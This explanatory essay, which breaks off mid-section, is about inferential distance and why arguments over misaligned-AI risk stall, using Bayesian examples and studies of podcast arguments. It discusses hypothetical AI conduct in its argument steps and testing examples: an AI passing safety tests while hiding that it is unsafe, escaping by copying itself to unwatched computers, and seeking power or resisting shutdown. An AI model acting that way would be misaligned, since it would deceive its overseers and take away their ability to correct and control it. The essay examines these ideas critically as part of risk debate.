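# Inferential distance and why arguments about AI outcomes stall in disagreement

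## What inferential distance is and where arguments about AI meet it

Inferential distance is the number of concepts and premises a listener must acquire before they can understand and judge an argument. Two chess players discussing an opening have almost no distance between them. Someone who has never seen a board must learn the moves, the aim of the game and some of why the centre matters before a claim about that opening means much. The distance depends on the argument as well as the people, so in a discussion of plumbing, the chess player may well be the one who lacks the background.

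The term "inferential distance" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). Yudkowsky has spent much of his career arguing that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and people who argue this with outsiders still cite his essay. For example, a May 2025 post about briefing more than 70 lawmakers on the threat from AI links to it.

*An intuitive explanation of inferential distance* (Acton, 2017) describes a person's beliefs as a network in which each belief rests on others. In one example, a speaker wants to convince someone that apples grow on trees, but discovers that the listener has never heard of trees, so there are two beliefs to explain instead of one. Acton separates this from a harder case, in which the listener insists that the plant with the apples on it is an unusually large fern. Adding a new belief is often much easier than replacing an existing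 one, and counting the missing steps does not show which of these the speaker has to do.

### Two claims in the 2007 essay

Yudkowsky illustrates a short inferential distance with a hunter-gatherer who finds a new oasis. The others already know what an oasis is, why it is a good idea to drink water and how to walk there, so the explanation takes one step, which is telling them where it is.

His example of a long distance is a biologist defending evolution. The biologist can tell a physicist that evolution is the simplest explanation, and the physicist, who learned the history of science from Newton to Einstein, takes this as a strong argument. Someone without that training finds it only mildly interesting, because simplicity has never helped them much with office politics or a broken car. They conclude that the biologist is infatuated with a theory, and the biologist concludes that non-scientists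 are idiots. Neither notices that the whole argument depended on a premise about simplicity that only the biologist held.

The example is not perfect. One reader commented on the essay that a young-earth creationist may understand the biologist completely and reply that "God did it" is simpler. That listener already holds a competing belief. The biologist's story best illustrates inferential distance when the listener has no settled view on the origin of species and merely doesn't see why simplicity should count for so much.

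Yudkowsky concludes from these cases that speakers and listeners both expect inferential distances to be short. Speakers go back one step when they need to go back two or more. "If you don't recurse far enough, you're just talking to yourself," he writes. Listeners expect to see the point in one step, and when they can't, they take the speaker for a crank. Telling listeners that they lack the background doesn't help either, because it sounds condescending. His evidence is his own experience of watching explanations fail, although psychologists have run experiments on closely related errors.

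He also argues that humans evolved in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, where everyone shared all their background knowledge and nobody was more than about one inferential step from anyone else. In his account, a person in such a band who said something with no obvious support was a liar or an idiot, and modern people have inherited the habit of judging speakers this way.

This is a conjecture, and the anthropology gives it mixed support. *Transmission networks of long-term and short-term knowledge in a foraging society*, a study of the BaYaka of central Africa, fits the oasis story fairly well. It found that peers tell each other where the food is, from childhood through adulthood. *Human major transitions from the perspective of distributed adaptations* describes a case that fits less well. Some Aboriginal groups in Australia occasionally had to cross country outside any one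 group's usual range to reach distant water in a drought. They recorded the routes in songs, body paintings and drawn signs, so directions alone were not enough for someone who did not know the songs.

Specialists are a bigger problem for the conjecture. Another of the essay's readers pointed out that shamans in some isolated cultures train for years, so much of what they know is unlikely to be common knowledge. Lightner, Heckelsmiller and Hagen (2021), in *Ethnoscientific expertise and knowledge specialisation in 55 traditional cultures*, searched ethnographic records on 60 cultures and found descriptions of people with expert knowledge of the natural or social world in 55 of them. Medical knowledge in particular tended to be specialised and secret, with healers treating people without sharing their methods. The sample includes farmers and herders as well as foragers, and the search deliberately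 looked for experts, so it can't show how much everyday knowledge people shared. But it does make Yudkowsky's claim that "all background knowledge is universal knowledge" look too strong.

The size of the band matters less than it might seem to. In *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*, Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014) interviewed Ache foragers in Paraguay and Hadza foragers in Tanzania about their dealings with people from other bands, covering 1,201 pairs of adults. They estimate that a man in either society would watch more than 300 other men make tools in his lifetime. These foragers clearly had a social world wider than one camp. But that much contact would also spread the same background through the whole tribe, so the finding could support Yudkowsky's argument as easily as weaken it.

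Other explanations don't depend on prehistory. People may misjudge how long explaining takes, as they do with most jobs. Or they may learn from experience what distance to expect, so someone who grew up among like-minded people expects short distances, while someone who has spent years among strangers does not. These ideas are testable in principle, because an inherited expectation should turn up everywhere and a learned one should weaken with practice. Another of the essay's readers defended the listener, arguing that refusing a claim until the speaker has laid out every step protects people from bogus claims, which they otherwise cannot tell apart from true ones at a large inferential distance.

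Which of these explanations is right doesn't matter for arguments about AI. If speakers and listeners do expect short inferential distances, their conversations will go wrong in the same way whether they inherited that expectation from the Pleistocene or learned it in school.

### Four terms in the argument about AI

The dispute about AI is a likely place for this to happen, partly because some of its technical terms are also everyday words.

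A misaligned AI pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the bad case, in which the system ends up pursuing goals that no human wants. The paper also lists a common misconception, that such a system would have to be conscious to threaten anyone.

That misconception probably comes from the word "goal". In this debate, a goal is the outcome a system's choices steer towards, whether or not the system has feelings or wishes. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense because its moves lead there reliably enough to beat most people, though nobody thinks it wants to win.

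Optimisation means searching or selecting among possibilities for those that score high on some criterion. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan recalls watching from her lab at Berkeley as AlphaGo, a Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. The criterion in Go was clear, because anyone can define whether a board is a winning one. She worried about how to direct the same growing power at the things people want in the real world, where nobody has written down what winning is. Arguments about AI use the word "optimisation" in two ways. Training a system is optimisation, since it repeatedly adjusts the system to raise a score, and the finished system may also optimise, by searching for actions that bring about some outcome.

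Credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain tomorrow expects rain but knows it might stay dry. In a written debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how far certain arguments about the pace of AI progress had shifted Yudkowsky's credences. The question makes sense only if an argument can change how strongly a person believes something without fully convincing them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence on misaligned AI in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that it poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In other words, she thought credences very close to 0 or 1 were hard to justify.

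### The argument in six steps

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the best-known careful version of the argument that misaligned AI is dangerous. It has six premises and a date for the catastrophe, by 2070. Speakers in public debates give shorter versions. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning of people who argue about AI risk as chains of steps, and it found one pessimistic chain 14 times, from 12 speakers. In that chain, very capable systems pursue goals that don't match human welfare, they acquire subgoals such as self-preservation, most possible goals have no place for humans, and so the systems displace us. With the missing steps restored, the argument is roughly as follows.

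1. Developers will build AI systems that are far more capable than people at most tasks.
2. Those systems will have goals, in the sense that their choices steer towards particular outcomes.
3. Almost any goal can go with high intelligence, so a system does not come to care about people merely by becoming more capable.
4. Training rewards what developers can measure, and can therefore leave a system with a goal they did not intend.
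5. Staying in operation and gaining resources and power help with almost any goal, so a system with an unintended goal has a reason to seek them, even at people's expense.
6. A sufficiently capable system that seeks power over people will get it and keep it, which would be an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or a collapse of civilisation from which there is no recovery.

Each step depends on the earlier ones, so a listener who stops at step 3 has little reason to think about step 5. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that Carlsmith makes each of his premises conditional on the ones before it.

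People who know every concept in the list still disagree about the argument. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses the version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which stresses how alien an AI's motives could be. The essay accepts that the concern has real force but argues for less worry than the book does, because developers don't need to build systems whose long-term goals would have to be safe under extreme optimisation. A listener who has crossed the whole inferential distance can judge the argument, and may still judge it wrong. The argument also covers only one route to disaster. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds that an AI that faithfully served human goals would be dangerous too, since plausibly no human can be trusted with that much power.

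Without a survey of each step, we can only estimate which ones an ordinary listener already accepts. Step 1, that developers will build very capable systems, needs no new concept. Plenty of people doubt it or expect it to take a long time, but they understand the claim. Most of step 6 needs no new concept either. Everyone has some idea of what it means to lose control to a stronger party, even if they want to hear how a computer program would take it. *Misalignment or misuse?* skips that question. It assumes an AI with the capacity to dominate humanity and considers what it would do, which is fair in a paper for specialists but would probably lose a general audience.

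Step 5, on power as a means, is partly familiar. People know that money helps with nearly any plan, but they are less used to applying this idea to a machine that feels no greed or fear. The step also contains a gap between the claim that power *would help* a system reach its goal and the claim that the system *will pursue* power, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* treats separately.

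Most of the new concepts are in the middle of the chain. Step 2 requires the thin sense of "goal", which doesn't imply wishes. Step 3 requires the idea that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Many listeners' experience suggests otherwise, because every highly intelligent being they have met was human, with a human childhood and mostly human sympathies. Step 4 requires some understanding of how training works, especially that developers don't type the goal in. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes two ways training can go wrong. In specification gaming, the system does what developers literally asked for but not what they intended. In goal misgeneralisation, developers specify the goal correctly, but the system competently pursues a different one in new situations.

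These are also the steps that a speaker who has known them for years is most likely to leave out. A summary of Yudkowsky's essay that LessWrong reprinted describes the general fault as explaining only the last step of an argument. With AI, that tends to produce something like "it will be smarter than us, so it will take over", which skips from step 1 to step 6. *Why They Disagree* records a similar chain (6 instances, 4 speakers), less common than the one about goals: AI surpasses human intelligence, a far more intelligent entity can predict and exploit us, and so we cannot control it. A listener has to learn very little to follow this chain, but is left wondering why the AI would want to exploit anybody, which the missing steps explain.

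A listener who has followed step 1 without trouble, and has heard nothing yet about steps 2 to 4, might have this conversation.

"An AI will not become kind by default," says the speaker.

"I don't see why that couldn't happen," says the listener.

"Because hardly any of the goals it could end up with involve being kind to people," says the speaker.

"But some of them do," says the listener, "and I still don't see why it couldn't end up with one of those."

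## How unstated premises decide the force of an argument

The speaker in this exchange thinks the argument is strong and the listener thinks it is weak, but both may be reasoning well. The speaker assumes, without saying so, that developers can't control which goal a system ends up with. On that assumption, it is worrying that hardly any possible goals involve kindness. But if developers can control the goal, the number of unkind goals hardly matters, just as the number of wrong phone numbers hardly matters to someone dialling from an address book.

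A background premise is a claim that an argument depends on and that the speaker takes for granted. When the speaker leaves it out, it is an unstated premise, and logicians call the argument an enthymeme. Most everyday arguments are enthymemes and work well. Someone who says "it's raining, take an umbrella" doesn't need to add that umbrellas keep the rain off. Leaving a premise out does no harm as long as the listener fills in the same one.

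When the listener doesn't share an argument's unstated premises, its wording is a poor guide to its strength. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) argue that strength depends on content, even for forms of argument that textbooks list as fallacies. One example is the argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence against a claim as support for it. "Nobody has found a leak, so there isn't one" is a good argument from a plumber who has just pressure-tested every pipe, but a bad one from someone who hasn't checked the pipes. The argument relies on the unstated premise that somebody would have found a leak if there were one, and only the plumber has good reason to believe that.

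### The arithmetic of a missing premise

Probability theory shows how much a background premise can matter. Let C be the conclusion that a highly capable AI would act against people's interests, and let B be the background premise that developers can't reliably control which goal it ends up with. A person's credence in C should then be

P(C) = P(C|B) × P(B) + P(C|not B) × P(not B)

where P(C|B) is the probability of C if B is true. The formula is a weighted average. It combines the credence the person would have in C if B were true with the one they would have if B were false, and the weights are how likely they think each case is.

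Suppose, using invented numbers, that the speaker and the listener agree that C has a probability of 0.6 if B is true and 0.05 if B is false. They differ only about B, to which the speaker assigns a probability of 0.95 and the listener 0.2. The speaker's credence in C is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.57, and the listener's is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.16. The speaker therefore thinks C is more likely than not and the listener thinks it is unlikely, though neither has made a mistake.

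The speaker could respond by strengthening the last step, from B to C, perhaps by explaining in more detail how an AI with the wrong goal would do harm. Suppose this goes very well and raises P(C|B) to 0.9. Alternatively, the speaker could go back and argue for B, raising the listener's credence in it to 0.8.

| | Credence in B | Probability of C if B is true | Credence in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
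| Listener at the start | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Listener after a better last step | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Listener after the speaker supplies the premise | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.49 |

Supplying the missing premise raises the listener's credence by 0.33, while improving the last step raises it by only 0.06. Even a last step that left no doubt would raise it only to 0.24, because the listener thinks B is probably false and so doesn't much care what would follow from it.

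This is hard for the speaker to see. The same improvement to the last step would raise the speaker's own credence in the conclusion from 0.57 to 0.86, so a speaker who tries out arguments on friends who already accept B will see it have a large effect. Once the listener's credence in B reaches 0.8, the improvement also adds 0.24 to their credence in the conclusion instead of 0.06, bringing it to 0.73.

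Godden and Zenker (2016), in *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency*, measure the force of an argument by how far it moves someone's credence in the conclusion. On this measure, the case for B has a force of 0.33 for the listener and almost none for a friend who was already at 0.95, so an argument's force depends on who hears it. Godden and Zenker also treat accepting a premise as a matter of degree, and allow for a threshold that a credence has to reach before someone accepts a claim. If the listener's threshold is 0.5, an explanation that triples their credence in C to 0.49 still leaves them just short of accepting it, and a speaker who only asks "are you convinced?" will think the explanation failed.

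A credence as low as 0.2 in B may look like stubbornness, but B often stands for several premises at once. A listener who gives a probability of 0.6 to one premise, 0.6 to a second if the first is true, and 0.6 to a third if the first two are true has a credence of only 0.22 in all three together. They find each premise more likely than not and the combination unlikely. (Some people distrust long arguments in general for this reason, which is a different explanation of their doubts from missing background.)

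The formula also can't distinguish Acton's two cases, the listener who lacks a belief and the listener who holds a competing one. A credence of 0.2 in B may come from someone who has considered B, doubts it, and needs evidence. It may also roughly describe someone who has never thought about B, pictures the AI as ordinary software that does what its makers specify, and needs an explanation.

Assuming a jump from 0.2 to 0.8 also favored the speaker. A listener might fully understand the premise and still put it at only 0.3. Their credence in C would then be about 0.22, no higher than after the better last step. The listener may also be right about B. If they have good reasons for their doubts, a full exchange of premises should lower the speaker's credence in C to 0.16.

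### Why the same evidence moves people differently

Background premises also affect how much people learn from evidence. Suppose an AI behaves well in a safety test. How much this should raise someone's confidence that it is safe depends on how likely an unsafe AI would be to behave well in the same test. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of evidence, is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update a belief, a person multiplies their prior odds on the claim by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, a higher ratio strengthens it and a lower one weakens it.

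Suppose, with invented numbers again, that two testers both think a safe AI would behave well with probability 0.95. A suspicious tester thinks an unsafe but capable system would probably behave well too, with probability 0.9, because it would gain by passing. A trusting tester thinks an unsafe system would usually reveal itself by behaving badly, and puts the probability that it behaves well at 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.9, or 1.06, for the suspicious tester and 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, for the trusting one. If both start from even odds that the system is safe, seeing it behave well brings the suspicious tester to 51% and the trusting tester to 83%.

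More evidence of the same kind widens the gap. The two testers started with the same confidence that the system was safe and watched the same tests. After three clean tests, counted as independent, the suspicious tester has barely moved, to 54%, while the trusting tester has reached 99%. As in the argument about the leak, they disagree about whether anyone has checked where a problem would show up.

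If the AI behaves badly in the first test instead, the suspicious tester's confidence that the AI is safe falls to 33%, and the trusting tester's falls to 6%. The suspicious tester is not simply a pessimist, because test results change this tester's mind only a little in either direction. Someone can sincerely say "look how well it behaves" or ask "what would change your mind, then?", but neither helps until somebody states the premise about what an unsafe system would do in a test.

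Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that the same evidence can move sound reasoners' beliefs in opposite directions. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is ahead. Alice believes Smith is playing white, so she concludes that he is the better player, while Bob believes Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. They could discuss the position for an hour without resolving their disagreement, but they would see why they disagree if they each mentioned who they thought was playing white.

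The paper also proves that if nothing else affects the evidence, people who agree about how a hypothesis produces it must revise their beliefs in the same direction, however different their starting points. If something else does affect the evidence, they can revise their beliefs in opposite directions. Jern and colleagues give the example of two doctors who read the same high cholesterol result and each become surer of a different diagnosis. This is reasonable if high cholesterol indicates one disease in patients with low blood sugar and the other in patients with high blood sugar, and the doctors have different expectations about this patient's blood sugar.

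In the AI example, the other factor is whether an unsafe system would hide that it is unsafe. Both testers became at least slightly more confident that the system was safe, but a still more suspicious person might become less confident. They might think that a safe system would sometimes fail through innocent mistakes and pass with probability 0.8, while an unsafe one would be careful and pass with probability 0.95. A pass would then lower their credence in safety from 50% to 46%. This follows correctly from what that person believes, though most people would find it perverse.

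These examples show that such disagreement can be rational, not that it usually is. Jern and colleagues apply their analysis to a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two fictional studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't, and both groups became more convinced of their own view. Lord and colleagues blamed biased thinking. Jern and colleagues reply that the participants may have believed that researchers tend to find what they expect, and that most researchers disagreed with them. A supporter would then discount the unfavourable study as the usual result from biased researchers and be impressed by the favourable one, and an opponent would do the reverse. Nobody knows whether the participants thought this, but a separate experiment by Jern and colleagues suggests that people tend to update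 in the directions their analysis predicts.

On standard Bayesian assumptions, different premises can't justify polarisation that people can predict in advance. Before the test, the trusting tester expects good behaviour with probability 0.575, which would take them to 83%, and bad behaviour with probability 0.425, which would take them to 6%. The average is 50%, where they started. This always holds on the standard assumptions, so nobody can rationally predict which way the evidence will shift them on average. *Rational Polarization* points out that this is true whatever people's background beliefs are, and mentions the work of Jern and colleagues as an approach that doesn't escape the problem. If someone can tell in advance that another evening of arguing about AI will leave them surer of their own side, their background premises don't make that rational on these assumptions. *Rational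 Polarization* goes on to defend predictable polarisation by rejecting the standard assumptions.

### What podcast guests leave out

Invented numbers can illustrate how an unstated premise would affect an argument, but not how often people leave one out. *Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, includes figures on how often this happens in its September 2026 revision. The study covers nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Fridman interviews researchers, executives and writers, often for two or three hours, so guests have far more time to explain themselves than in most interviews.

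Language models first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. DeepSeek and Claude then separately broke each summary down into conclusions and the premises behind them, and GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models marked each premise as stated or unstated. They inferred the unstated premises from what the guest must have been assuming for the reasoning to hold together.

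They also sorted the premises into five types. A factual premise is about how things are or were, and a forecast is about what will happen. A causal premise connects a cause to an effect. An example is AI researcher Yann LeCun's claim that good AI systems can be used to stop rogue ones. A definitional premise is about what counts as something, and an evaluative premise is about what is good or bad.

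Of the 1,943 conclusions about AI risk in the final set, 76.0% rest on at least one unstated premise. Guests left out 42.5% of their evaluative premises, 39.7% of definitional premises and 32.3% of causal premises.

The 76.0% figure is less alarming than it sounds. A typical chain of reasoning in the study has five premises. If speakers left out each premise independently with a probability of one in four, 76% of five-premise chains would be missing at least one. The figure also counts harmless omissions, like the one about umbrellas, along with those that leave a listener unable to follow the argument.

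Some of the omissions clearly matter. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and concluded that fears of AI destroying humanity are unfounded speculation. The models filled in the unstated premise that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim. Someone who accepts that premise will find the argument strong, but it has little force for Yudkowsky, another guest, who thinks a misaligned AI could plausibly improve itself and kill everyone.

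Optimists about AI, such as Andreessen, skip steps in their arguments, and so do pessimists. In the study, the proportion of premises left unstated didn't differ significantly between optimistic, pessimistic and neutral conclusions. Pessimistic conclusions did rest on slightly more premises, about half a premise more than neutral ones after allowing for the topic and the type of speaker.

### Where the disagreements begin

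To find where optimists and pessimists disagree, the study then pairs every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different person, which gives 9,182 pairs. The models first checked whether one person could hold both conclusions at once, and found 7,526 pairs where nobody could. They then looked for contradictory premises and checked which of these conflicts would disappear if the two sides settled another one. A conflict that doesn't depend on any other is a root of the disagreement.

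| Type of premise | Share of the roots | Share expected from how common the type is |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Causal premises and forecasts make up about two thirds of the roots, far more than their frequency would predict. For example, neither LeCun nor the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wants humanity to die out, but the models found seven conflicts between them, three of them roots. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could contain bad ones, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology is any guide when a mistake could be final.

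This partly fits the idea that missing background causes the disagreement, since most steps in the argument about misaligned AI are causal claims or forecasts. But the types of premise that guests omit most often, evaluative and definitional, account for only about 15% of the roots of disagreement. People seem to leave out mainly what they expect others to share, and on existential risk that expectation is usually correct. Still, guests left out nearly a third of their causal premises, the type that accounts for the largest share of the roots.

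The pairs can't show that anyone misunderstood anyone. The study paired guests from different episodes, often years apart, so most were never answering each other. Two people can also reject each other's premises while understanding them completely, as LeCun and Yampolskiy may well do. And guests on one podcast, speaking in public to a host who already knows the subject, may leave out different things from someone explaining AI risk to a relative.

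Using language models for every step is another reason for caution. Two doctoral students checked the chains from 30 summaries and fully accepted 196 of 200, an improvement on an earlier version, where at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109. But models had also written the summaries that the students checked the chains against. In the existential-risk pairs, the two models, working separately, found the same conflict 74.2% of the time and agreed on its exact location in the chains only 59.9% of the time.

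People also have trouble finding unstated premises. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) treats the task as interpretation and criticises earlier collections of arguments that didn't allow for this. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found moderate agreement between models and people about what a text implies. The human judges agreed with each other least on the more subjective steps. On one set of questions about social situations, their agreement was 65.1% when reviewing corrections to an inference, compared with 83.2% on a simpler sorting task.

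The number of missing premises in an argument is partly a choice. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) describes asking a model for one, two or three intermediate steps between a premise and a claim. Inferential distance has the same problem, because one person may count three premises in a gap where another counts one. Comparing two listeners' distances from the same argument makes sense as long as the list of steps stays fixed, but an absolute count doesn't mean much.

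A model may also miss a premise that a newcomer would ask about immediately. The study breaks one of Yudkowsky's arguments into seven premises and marks them all as stated. These premises cover how a sufficiently intelligent AI could find security flaws, get onto the internet, copy itself to a computer that nobody is watching closely and hide what it had done, but not why it would want to escape. Yudkowsky may have explained that elsewhere in the interview.

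## The premises about optimisation and goals that listeners often lack

The usual explanation of why an AI would try to escape relies on four premises that most people have never had a reason to consider: a process can optimise without wanting anything, high intelligence can go with almost any goal, power is useful for almost any goal, and good behaviour in training doesn't determine which goal a system has. The explanation doesn't involve feelings, but a newcomer who asks why an AI would want to escape is probably picturing a person. People escape because they are unhappy, and a computer program presumably isn't.

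### Optimisation without a wish

Suppose we want to turn on as many of 20 lights as possible, and each has its own switch. The switches have 2^20 possible settings, or 1,048,576, and only one of them turns on every light. Someone who set all the switches by tossing coins would need about a million attempts on average to find it. A much faster method is to pick a switch at random, flip it, and flip it back if that left fewer lights on. If ten lights are off at the start, this method turns on every light after about 59 picks on average. A machine could follow it without having a plan or knowing what a light is.

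Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) puts a number on results like this by asking how rare they are. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divide by the number of possible outcomes, and take the negative base-2 logarithm:

optimisation power in bits = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

Having all 20 lights on is the best of 1,048,576 settings, so it scores 20 bits. Stopping with one light off scores 15.6 bits, because 21 settings are at least that good. The formula has no term for wanting or understanding.

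Someone without this premise tends to assume that only a mind can steer towards an outcome. Research on how people learn about evolution suggests that this assumption is hard to shift. Natural selection keeps small changes that help, much as the rule for the lights does, and so produces eyes and wings that nobody intended. Yet Kelemen (2012) reports that misconceptions about it persist among school students, undergraduates and even many teachers trained to teach it. She traces many of these misconceptions to biases seen in preschool children.

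*Diagnostic of students' misconceptions using the Biological Concepts Instrument (BCI)* describes a question from a standard test that asks where differences in body size among three species of lizard most likely came from. Only 33.7% of students chose random genetic changes and sexual recombination. Others chose answers such as that the lizards needed to change to survive. *Darwin's tales*, a study of how children's books present evolution, describes the related mistake of thinking that organisms consciously decide to evolve.

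Chi (2005), in *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes*, offers a general explanation. Some processes are direct, like the circulation of blood, which moves because the heart pumps it. Others are emergent, like the spread of dye through water, where the dye appears to flow although nothing pushes it along. Chi thinks people are disposed, perhaps from birth, to treat every process as direct. To understand natural selection, students then have to move it into the emergent category, which many of them lack, and this is harder than learning a new fact. She suggests teaching the category itself so that students can recognise other emergent processes.

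*Promoting scientific literacy in evolution through citizen science* notes that people who accept evolution also hold these misconceptions, and that the misconceptions are remarkably hard to correct through teaching. Religious objections therefore don't account for all of them, and someone can agree with a conclusion but misunderstand the mechanism. The same probably happens with AI, where a person may fear a takeover because they imagine machines coming to resent us.

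Evolution is an imperfect comparison because developers do intend an AI to turn out a certain way when they train it. Listeners who assume this are mistaken only if they also assume that the system can't steer toward outcomes its developers didn't intend.

Yudkowsky argues that we should call something an optimiser only when naming its goal helps us predict what will happen. This is his answer to a sceptic who might say that this sense of optimisation covers everything. The sceptic could point out that *The ground of optimization* (2020) compares optimising systems to a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley from wherever it starts inside, and that any string of 30 coin tosses is the best possible result on some ranking. But if we already know that a coin always lands heads, giving the coin a goal doesn't help us predict anything more. Naming a strong chess program's goal does help, because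 most of us can predict that it will win even though we can't predict its moves.

The measure itself has several weaknesses:

- It ignores effort. A million rounds of coin tossing and 59 picks under the rule both end at 20 bits, and one early reader complained that the formula doesn't count trials.
- It ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) tries to fix this by scoring outcomes relative to the worst one, but then adding an imaginary terrible outcome that could never happen makes the score as low as you like.
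- It depends on what would have happened otherwise. A commenter on that post observed that getting a taco takes far more optimisation in a desert than in Berkeley, and that working out the default is most of the problem.
- A high score isn't always evidence of an optimiser. Another commenter imagined knowing that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against one, even though it had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening by luck.

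Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate the figure for most real problems. The measure is useful because it makes the concept precise, but nobody can use it to work out how dangerous a particular AI is.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tries to show how a system without wishes could still be dangerous. It tells a story about a text model with no desires, no memory and no ability to plan for more than a few seconds. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that would ask the model for ideas, ask it again for code to carry out each idea, and run the code. The model suggests this program only because it is a good answer to the question. In the story's worst branch, the program improves itself until it is out of control.

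The story illustrates how a system could cause harm without wanting anything, which many people assume is impossible. It isn't evidence that this would happen, and in the main version the user reads the program and sensibly doesn't run it.

Specialists disagree more about how far arguments like this apply to real systems. In an online debate between two AI safety researchers, one held that training a perfect optimiser in the real world on a fixed written objective would almost certainly lead to an existential catastrophe. He therefore wanted a better argument for safety than the imperfection of our optimisers. The other thought this was like opposing bigger bombs because a big enough one would form a black hole. He pointed out that the standard method of training neural networks is already better than any human at producing them. He argued that even a much better version, applied to small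 labelled pictures, would only memorise them, because nothing in that task pushes the network towards general intelligence.

The defender replied that the argument doesn't need perfection, only a system significantly more capable than humans at pursuing goals. The defender added that if we knew bombs above some unknown size would destroy the Earth, that would be a good reason to stop making them bigger. The critic still thought the argument left out the important part, which was how much information about the world, and how much contact with it, a system needs before it becomes dangerous. Without that, the limiting case shows that there is a danger somewhere but not how close we are to it. After half a dozen replies, one of them remarked that they were still confused about each other's arguments, even though there was very little inferential distance between them.

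In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that one gap in the case for existential risk is that "goal-directed" can mean much less than maximising utility. A utility maximiser always does whatever best serves one fixed scale of value, and it plausibly would try to control everything. Grace instead imagines a house-tidying robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. The robot would reliably tidy houses without searching for new ways to do it or changing itself to become more single-minded.

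Developers have commercial reasons to build systems that can pursue an objective without supervision, but they also have reasons to stop short of building a maximiser. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules over staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Nobody knows where future systems will fall between the reflex robot and the maximiser, and much of the argument depends on it.

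### Cleverness and good intentions

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that high intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any goal. A chess program shows the idea on a small scale. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score it gives each position, the program searches just as fast and as deeply for ways to lose.

Listeners who lack this premise often say that a truly intelligent system would know better. They may be confusing knowing what people value with caring about it. A good con artist understands trust, loneliness and greed better than most of us do, and this makes the con more effective. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* quotes a fictional example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system has the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours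 to every living human so that it can test millions of compounds. Such a system could know that people would object, but nothing in its goal would make it take their objections into account.

Some philosophers would dispute the thesis because they think anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have at least some motive not to do it. If so, a system clever enough to reach correct moral judgements would have some motive to act on them. This is a serious position, but it offers limited comfort. The motive might be weaker than the system's other motives, as it is in people who do things they admit are wrong. A system could also predict very accurately what humans call wrong without making any moral judgements of its own.

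The more practical objection is that developers don't pick minds at random from all possible minds. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that examples like Russell's assume a system that receives its goal as a bare instruction and barely understands what the instruction was for. Language models aren't like that. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on the grounds that its aim was to save lives.

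This is good evidence that the model understood what a person giving the instruction would want. It is weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do, because a system with some other goal might well give the same answer. Clean safety tests barely changed the suspicious tester's view for the same reason.

Thorstad's point and the orthogonality thesis can both be true, since the first is about the systems developers are likely to build and the second is about what is possible. The thesis therefore supports a weaker conclusion than speakers sometimes suggest. It removes one reason for optimism, the idea that intelligence automatically brings good goals, but it doesn't show that bad goals are likely. A speaker who wants to claim that they are needs an argument about training.

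### Why power is useful for almost any goal

An AI whose goal is to keep a reservoir full can't do that after somebody switches it off, whether or not it fears death. Instrumental convergence is the general claim that staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro made an early case for it in 2008 under the name "basic AI drives", and Bostrom gave the best-known statement of it in 2012.

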